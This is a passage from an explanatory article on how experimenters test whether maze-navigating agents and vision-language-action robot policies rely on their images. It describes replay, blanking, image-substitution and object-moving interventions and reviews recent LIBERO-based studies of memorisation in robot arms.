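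Saliency maps need the same separation, but they are harder to compare because the agent chooses where it goes. In an unseen maze it may spend most of the episode facing a wall, which could by itself change its average saliency map. The experimenter can reduce this problem by comparing saliency maps for matched views from both kinds of maze, such as the approach to a left turn at the same distance. With a recurrent agent, the steps leading up to each view should match as well, since its memory affects how it responds to the image. If saliency falls on the opening in both kinds of maze, the network is at least sensitive to openings outside its training mazes. If it falls on the opening only in training mazes, the agent may have been recognising the place.

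## Which tests show directly that behaviour depends on the image?

Most of what an agent has learned about its maze no longer holds in an unseen layout, so it could fail there for many reasons. An experimenter can test whether an agent uses its images in the maze where it trained by keeping that maze and changing one thing. Four interventions work for almost any agent: replaying its recorded actions without running the agent, blanking or freezing its images, substituting an image from another point on the route, and moving one object.

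### Replaying the actions without the agent

The experimenter records the actions from a successful episode, resets the maze to the same start state and replays the actions without the agent. If the replay reaches the goal, the task did not require sight. The agent may still have used sight, because a deterministic maze gives the same result for the same actions, whichever policy produced them.

Replaying an agent's recorded actions is more informative when starting positions vary or the environment sometimes repeats the previous action at random. If the agent succeeds in 95% of these episodes but its best recorded sequence succeeds in only 10%, the agent must be responding to something that differs between episodes. That could still be a collision or its own velocity rather than the image.

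*VLCP* (2026) makes a related comparison for a robot controlled by code that a language model writes. One version of the system writes its code once per episode, while the other can rewrite it during the episode in response to feedback. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in success comes from the feedback. The code receives exact object positions from the simulator, so the comparison tests feedback in general rather than sight.

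### Blind baselines

A blind baseline, trained like the sighted agent but without images, is harder to beat than replay because it can learn to react to collisions, as the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues did.

The blind baseline measures how well an agent can do without images, not how much a particular sighted agent relies on them. If the blind agent succeeds in 96% of episodes and the sighted one in 98%, the sighted agent may still depend completely on its images, since nothing in training discouraged it from using them. To test this, the experimenter has to interfere with the images the sighted agent receives.

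### Blanking or freezing the image

A blank image has the same colour in every pixel, and a frozen image repeats the first frame of the episode. If the agent still completes the route with either image, it did not need the changing view. But it may use its images when they are available and rely on memory otherwise.

Failure with blank images is harder to interpret, because a blank image is unfamiliar and may disrupt any network. For example, the recurrent agent on the ten-cell loop has a memory that works like a clock hand, advancing 36° per step. The image also enters each memory update, so an unfamiliar image might make the hand advance 40° instead. After nine steps the hand would be 36°, or one cell, too far ahead, and the agent would turn too early. It would fail even though it had never used what the images showed.

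A frozen image at least shows the agent a familiar view, although it is unusual for the view to stay the same while the agent moves. Blanking the image for a single step also disrupts the agent less than blanking it for a whole episode. In both cases, the experimenter should record the agent's actions as well as whether it reaches the goal.

### Substituting an image from another moment

In the five-move grid, the agent normally sees a red door at B2 and goes right. At C2 it normally sees a blue painting and goes up. The experimenter can show it the blue painting at B2 instead of the red door. A clock policy would still go right, while an image-lookup policy would go up.

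This test uses only images that the agent has seen before, and the expected result is a particular action instead of a general decline. Disruption is therefore a less likely explanation, especially if the test includes a control, such as showing the lamp from A2 at B2. The lamp also calls for a move to the right, so the action should not change. The experiment with altered scores in Amidar had no such control.

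Memory can hide the effect of a substituted image. Suppose memory adds 3 to the score for going right, and the red door adds another 2. If the painting replaces the door and adds 2 to the score for going up, right still has the higher score, 3 to 2. But the probability of going up, considering only these two actions, rises from 0.7% to 27%. The experimenter should therefore compare action probabilities as well as the most probable action.

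### Moving one object

An image-lookup policy and a general visual policy respond in the same way to a substituted view. To tell them apart in the familiar maze, the experimenter can move only one object. This requires a junction, so suppose that C2 had a fork throughout training, with the painting beside the opening that leads up and a dead end to the right. If the experimenter then moves the painting beside the dead end, an agent that follows paintings will go right.

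If the agent still goes up, it may be using other parts of the view, so this result doesn't show that it ignores its images. If it changes course, it may only be reacting to an unfamiliar scene. Moving an object that never marked the route, such as the lamp, controls for that.

### What each policy should do

The table gives the predicted results for the grid with the fork. It assumes that the agent trained from one starting position, relies on a single strategy and is not disrupted by unfamiliar images.

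| Test | Clock policy | Dead reckoning | Image-lookup policy | General visual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed actions | Succeeds: same actions, same result | Succeeds: same actions, same result | Succeeds: same actions, same result | Succeeds: same actions, same result |
| Blank images | Succeeds: the step number is enough | Succeeds: past movements are enough | Fails: no action goes with a blank | Fails: there is no cue to follow |
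| First image frozen | Succeeds: the step number still advances | Succeeds: past movements are still available | Fails: it repeats the first action | Fails: the cue never changes |
| Image from another moment | Usual action: the image has no influence | Usual action: the image has no influence | Action stored for the substituted view | Action that the substituted cue calls for |
| Painting moved to the dead end | Usual turn: the step number is the same | Usual turn: the estimated position is the same | Usual turn or an arbitrary one: the view only partly matches | Turns towards the painting: the cue has moved |
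| New start | Usually fails: the timing is wrong | Usually fails: it tracks from the wrong place | Succeeds if training included the views there | Succeeds if the cue is visible |
| Unseen layout | Usually fails: the route is different | Usually fails: the remembered route is wrong | Usually fails: the views are new or misleading | Succeeds if the cue still marks the way |

The clock policy and dead reckoning give the same result in every row. The experimenter can tell them apart by blocking one move, since only an agent using dead reckoning would detect the failure and try again.

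In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a recurrent agent completes the forked route in 99 of 100 episodes, and its saliency map is brightest on the painting. Replaying its recorded actions also reaches the goal every time, so the task does not require sight. When the agent is given blank images, it succeeds in only 3 of 100 episodes. This suggests that it uses its images, but a policy that chose actions by timing alone could also fail if the blank images disrupted it.

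The experimenter next shows the agent the view from C2 while it is at B2, and the agent goes up in 93 of 100 trials. When it sees the lamp instead, it goes right in 98 of 100. An agent using a clock policy or dead reckoning would have gone right in both cases, so neither can be the agent's main strategy. When the painting is moved beside the dead end, the agent still goes up in 90 of 100 trials, contrary to what we would predict if it followed paintings.

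When released at B2, the agent immediately goes right and reaches the goal in 96 of 100 episodes. But in unseen layouts where a painting marks the correct opening, it chooses correctly at 51% of forks, compared with 50% for a blind baseline. These results indicate that the agent uses image lookup. The painting may help it recognise C2, which would explain the saliency map, but the agent has not learned that paintings mark the way.

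### Robot policies and their test scenes

Much of the recent evidence from such interventions concerns robot arms. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements. Most VLAs learn by imitation, which means they are trained to reproduce movements that people demonstrated. As with training on reward, this leaves it unclear which information the network uses. If the demonstrated movement follows equally well from the object's position, the general look of the scene or the wording of the instruction, the network can learn to copy it from any of these.

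LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, is the usual test. *LoLA* (2025) describes its four suites, each with ten tasks and demonstrations by people who controlled the arm remotely. In the standard procedure, which *PAIR* (2026) follows, a policy attempts each task 50 times from official initial states. Scores are now close to the maximum. *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) reports 1,976 successes in 2,000 attempts.

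Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test scenes have the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as in training, and that only the objects' initial positions change, by amounts too small to notice. They tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5) on harder versions of the tasks. All three had scored above 90% on the standard versions. When objects were moved to clearly different positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, while π0.5 reached 38% on one suite.

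Their examples resemble the interventions above. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed on nothing. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked it up. The arm made almost the same movement as before when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorise action sequences and scene layouts. The test with the missing bottle shows that the arm's destination didn't depend on seeing the bottle. But the rest of the scene was still visible, and the network could have used it to identify the task, as in image lookup. The meaningless instruction tests the use of language rather than sight, and a policy that ignores its instruction may rely even more on the image.

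### Attention maps and knockouts in VLA-Trace

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) conclude more favourably in *VLA-Trace* that VLAs are good at "visually grounded trajectory generation" but poor at following the details of instructions. Part of their evidence is attention, the weights that set how much a network's action outputs draw on each patch of the image. They took the 10% of patches with the most attention and the area that the simulator marked as robot or task object, and measured the overlap as a share of the total area covered by either.

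The overlap was 0.20 for OpenVLA and 0.22 for π0.5. Randomly scattered patches should score below about 0.1, however large the marked area, so the attention was not random. In tasks with two stages, it also moved from the first object to the second. However, a fixed scene could produce the same pattern. If the stove and the pot are always in nearly the same places, attention that follows a fixed schedule or the arm will reach each object at the right time.

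In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues blocked the connections that carry information from the image or text to the actions. The network first processes the images and instruction together, then generates actions from both. The table shows success rates when they blocked one source while the network generated actions, with 200 episodes per cell. LIBERO-10 is the suite of long tasks.

| Policy and condition | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
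|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unmodified | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, no text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5, no images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, unmodified | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, no text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, no images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

These knockouts have the same weakness as blank images, since neither network had ever worked without the blocked connections. Shi and colleagues therefore describe them as tests of what is necessary under one intervention. As a control, they blocked only the words of the instruction in π0.5, and performance fell by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 95.9 when they blocked the images. But images take up far more of the input than a short instruction, so the two interventions are not equally disruptive.

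Information from the image and the instruction is also mixed by the time the network generates actions. In π0.5, the image representations already contain information from the instruction, so blocking them removes some of that information too. In OpenVLA, the text comes after the image, and its representations can include information from the image. This may explain why OpenVLA sometimes succeeds with its images blocked.

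Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that the models use the camera image. They painted background over the target object in the image, which lowered average success by 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. The object itself was still there, so an arm that only repeated a stored movement should have picked it up as usual.

The policies therefore needed their images. "Visually grounded" also suggests that the arm goes to wherever it sees the object. But a policy that recognised the scene and recalled a destination could also fail when part of the scene disappeared. Tests in LIBERO's original scenes can't distinguish between these two kinds of policy, because the object is almost always in its usual place.

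### When the target moves

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested whether behaviour depends on the image by moving the target. They ran six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on five tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, instead of relying on overall success. In one condition, the requested object swapped places with another. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

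To find out why the arm went to the old position, the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) and the small model SmolVLA, moved the arm to where the scene's original task would have taken it. This closely resembles image lookup. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved the arm to where the newly requested object had been during training. These models had learned to associate an instruction with a place. None of the four maze policies includes this shortcut, because a maze agent receives no instructions.

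In π0.5, attention linked to the object's name followed the object to its new position, where it was 6.4 times the image average. Someone who saw only that attention map would have expected the arm to go there too. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked two routes by which the instruction could influence the action. One passes through the image representations, where the network can match the object's name to the image, and the other runs directly from the instruction to the action.

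Under a stricter count that excluded places associated with other tasks, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. Disruption from the blocking might explain a fall but can hardly explain the rise, so the direct route must have been steering the arm towards the old position. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes, where the conflict had not been visible because both routes led to the same place.

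The distance of the move also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers moved three objects to new positions and left the old positions empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the target, followed by how often the policy completed the task.

| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100%, 47.5% | 55%, 57.5% | 24%, 6% |
| π0-FAST | 80%, 17.5% | 50%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
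| π0 | 42.5%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5%, 0% | 2.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

(An arm can complete the task after first closing elsewhere, so the second figure can be higher.)

Zhang and colleagues suggest that memory may determine the general destination while nearby visual feedback adjusts the grasp. This would reconcile much of what *VLA-Trace* found with the results of *LIBERO-PRO*. Hiding the target disrupts the final adjustment even when the arm goes to the right area, and moving it far leaves the arm searching in the wrong area. The explanation fits π0.5 better than OpenVLA-OFT, which rarely found even the nearest targets in this experiment.

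Success rates alone can make a policy seem less responsive to the image than it is. When objects moved in LIBERO-PRO's Spatial suite, SmolVLA's gripper first closed on the target in 88.8% of episodes, but it never completed the task. Results also depend on the test. LIBERO-Plus, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, changes seven factors, including the camera's viewpoint, the robot's initial state and the object layout. π0.5 succeeded in 85.8% of episodes when the layout changed in LIBERO-Plus, compared with an average of 31.7% when objects moved in LIBERO-PRO.

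### Replaying activations instead of actions

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran over 420,000 trials with five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and a sixth policy that takes no instructions. In their main experiment, they recorded a network's internal activations during task A, then inserted them at every step while the same network was given the scene and instruction for task B. They counted the resulting action as an override if it was more similar to the original action for A than to the one for B. They excluded steps where the two similarities were within 0.05 of each other.

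| Policy | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The exclusion matters for X-VLA, where 60% of steps were too close to count. For π0.5 it affected only 0.3%.

Grant and colleagues interpret the overrides as evidence that the policies contain motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why the policies fail when objects move. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate actions. By then the network has largely determined its movement, so replaying the activations is almost the same as replaying the actions. The arm should follow the old path even if the network originally chose that path by looking at the object.

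Their experiment with a real robot arm supports this objection. They moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the old coordinates in all 50 trials, while the unmodified π0.5 went to the object's new position. This agrees with the simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which π0.5 always reached targets that had moved less than 20 cm. The unmodified policy therefore used current information about the object's position, at least over short distances.

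Grant and colleagues also report that most of the VLAs give vision priority over language when the scene makes the goal clear. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of the Object tasks, but π0.5 completed 31.6% and SmolVLA none. Each scene in this suite is normally paired with one task, so a policy can infer the task from the scene alone. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, π0.5 responded to the instruction, though usually by going to the wrong place. The fixed pairing of scenes and instructions could therefore explain much of the disagreement about language.

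The figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA are also limited by fixed starts, because all 50 episodes of each task begin from the same initial state. The 500 episodes in each suite therefore cover only ten starting scenes, and they don't show how the policies would respond to other arrangements.

### Which features are memorised?

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, looked for memorisation inside the networks. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. The researchers called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many episodes, and memorised if it was tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task.

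They labelled 30 features by hand and used these to train classifiers for the rest, one for each of two training datasets. Each classifier estimates the probability that a feature is general from four statistics. For LIBERO, the formula is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here o is the average number of times the feature switches on in an episode where it appears, c is the share of episodes where it appears, a is its average peak strength, and r is the fraction of the episode for which it typically stays on.

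By this measure, 97.4% of the features in π0.5's vision-language layers and 99.6% of those in OpenVLA were memorised after training on LIBERO. The figure was 89.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a more varied collection of real robot recordings. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse datasets produce more general features.

The formula makes these percentages hard to take at face value. Suppose a feature switches on exactly once in every LIBERO episode, for a tenth of the episode, with a peak strength of 0.5. A feature that marked the moment of a grasp could behave this way. The classifier gives it a 43% probability of being general and so labels it memorised. The DROID classifier has different weights and would give a feature with the same statistics a probability of 80%. Part of the difference between the datasets may therefore come from the classifiers. The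 researchers also acknowledge that a dataset's composition can cause a general feature to be labelled memorised.

Their interventions provide more direct evidence. Strengthening a feature that normally appeared just before a grasp made the arm hover above the target without picking it up. Strengthening one associated with carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Each intervention had its effect in three LIBERO tasks. These features affect behaviour across tasks, but the destinations were in their usual places, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy used the image to locate them or had memorised their positions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four statistics to label features in other robot policies, so any weakness in those statistics also affects that work.

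### Lifting heavier objects

The most recent of these studies, *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026), uses "replay" in a different sense. Xu tested whether policies change how they lift an object when it becomes heavier. Probes could predict an object's mass from the activations of seven VLAs better than chance, though less well than properties such as its category or material. To test whether the policies used this information, Xu made objects heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks and ran six VLAs 20 times on each. In 13 tasks the instruction indicated the change, for example by mentioning a "full carton of milk". In the other ten, coffee or soup was visible in the container.

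Xu compared the ten commands that followed each grasp. R is the average difference between lifts of the original object and lifts of the heavier one, divided by the average difference between repeated lifts of the same object. An R of 1 means the added weight and its cue made no more difference than ordinary variation. Most values were close to 1.

The exceptions did not reflect the container's weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full container (R = 1.38 for vertical movement), but also when it mentioned an empty one (1.35). When the contents were visible, π0-FAST and a model called VLA-JEPA lifted faster (1.33 and 1.15), whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

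The experiment supports Xu's conclusion that the policies do not reliably adapt their movements to mass, but it doesn't show that they repeat movements without using the image. Each object stayed in its original position, so a policy that tracked position perfectly from the image could have made the same lift. The faster lifts of π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA show that a change in the image altered their actions. In LIBERO's training scenes, an object's mass depends only on its size, and a mug never becomes heavier because it is full, so the policies had no reason to learn that visible coffee calls for a different lift.
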